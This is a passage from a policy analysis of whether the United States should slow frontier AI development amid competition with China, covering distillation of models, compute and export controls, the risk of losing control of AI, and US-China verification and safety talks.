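The calculation so far assumes that Chinese companies would keep going at full speed. The AI Futures Project disputes this, because much of China's progress depends on American work, and Chinese developers would have less to copy if American companies stopped advancing. Chinese developers use algorithms that Americans discovered, and they "distil" American models by training their own models on the American ones' answers. They may also steal models outright, since American companies are far from secure against a determined government.

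The group therefore estimates that China, which is four to eight months behind, would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. This means Chinese developers would progress at only a third to two-thirds of their present speed. At that rate, a three-month American halt would shorten the American lead by one to two months.

The best reply is that even on the group's own estimate, the United States' lead would shrink every month, because a slowdown would slow it more than China. Chinese companies would also adapt, perhaps by putting more of their computing power into original research once copying was no longer worthwhile. The estimate is a judgment by a small group that favours a slowdown, and nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from copying.

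Whether waiting helps rivals also depends on what is delayed. Distillation needs access to the model's answers, so delaying a public release keeps Chinese laboratories from copying the model as well as Chinese customers from using it. Amodei's waiting period and the nine-month rule would restrict research but not sales. A Chinese laboratory could therefore distil the product and use the copy to improve its next model while the American developer was still waiting to use the original for research. The copy would probably be weaker, and the developer could try to block suspicious customers, but these rules would need strong protection against distillation to avoid helping rivals.

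If spies could steal a superhuman model as soon as an American company had trained it, getting there first would gain the United States almost nothing. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing capabilities while hurrying to improve security might produce a larger lead when it matters most. This is plausible only if the company spends the extra time on security, as Anthropic did during its six-week training delay.

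### Whether the United States could regain a lost lead

The main reason to doubt the second premise is the American lead in computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which implies that American companies could probably speed up again if China came close.

American controls on chip exports are meant to keep that advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and he thought the companies were "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending his government's policy, so his guess deserves some caution.

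Chinese developers could get around the controls by renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department restricted these rentals too in the week of 16 November, AsiaOne reports.

The AI Futures Project relies on this ability to recover when it proposes that the United States slow down and speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. The United States would have to notice in time, but a Chinese laboratory could keep its best model secret and use it only for research, and American intelligence might learn of it months later. Congress or an agency would then have to lift the restrictions, and companies would need time to resume large training runs. A law could shorten this process by saying in advance what evidence of Chinese progress would end the restrictions.

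The premise would be true if AI automated AI research and the first country to achieve this advanced so fast that no other country could catch up. A lead of a few weeks might then be decisive. But the winner would also be building systems much faster than people could test them, so anyone who accepts this forecast has an unusually strong safety reason to want a pause, as well as a reason to fear one.

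### What the lead is worth

In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). It is reasonable to fear a dictatorship with the most powerful AI, since it could use such systems against its own people as well as its neighbours. But comparing that loss with the value of public approval requires considering how likely each outcome is. Suppose waiting raises the chance of losing the lead by one percentage point and lowers the chance of losing control of AI by two. Waiting is then worthwhile unless losing the lead would be more than twice as bad as losing control. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" leaves out the possibility that a country builds the most powerful system first and cannot control it.

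Enow adds that a democracy that abandons its institutional checks to compete might lose the system of government that made its innovation possible, even if it wins the race. She thinks openness is itself an advantage, because independent scrutiny exposes failures and attracts allies. She offers little evidence, but the danger is real if governments can cite rivalry every time they want to skip approval. The race has no agreed end, so a government could use it to put off public decisions indefinitely.

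Most decisions about AI also have little to do with competition between countries. If American landlords wait six months for permission to let the contract assistant sign leases, China's military gains nothing. The delay might slightly reduce the income that pays for the developer's next model, but the developer would still have its other customers. Competition is a serious objection to long halts in frontier research and to delays in military use, but it is a poor reason to let AI sign leases, screen job applicants or advise patients before anyone has approved it.

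### What an agreement with China would change

If the United States and China both waited three months, the American lead would stay the same. An agreement to wait would therefore remove the first premise, at least between the two countries. This is why the AI Futures Project expects an agreement to gain far more time than an American slowdown alone.

Each country would need to know that the other was complying. An American regulator can send auditors into a company and punish it for lying, but it cannot do this to the Chinese state. The group therefore wants better verification hardware, such as taps on data-centre networks that would show how companies use their chips. Inspectors would also have to find computing power hidden from the agreement ("dark compute"). Without such preparation, each government might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time to prove that it had stopped.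 Negotiators would probably need years to settle this, but engineers could start building the equipment now.

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be useful for any later agreement to wait, since both governments would need to recognise the same dangerous capability.

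EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not reveal who will staff the incident channel or what happens after an alert. The dialogue also includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This time the American president resisted joint restraint, which fits badly with the claim that America must race because China refuses to cooperate. But Xi gave up nothing by saying this, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the country ahead to be careful.

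Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which would be very different commitments. AsiaOne mentions no way to verify either.

Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". These aims are in tension. Chip controls protect the lead that allows the United States to wait, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the latest controls as a threat to the improved relations that any agreement depends on. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs still unsettled.
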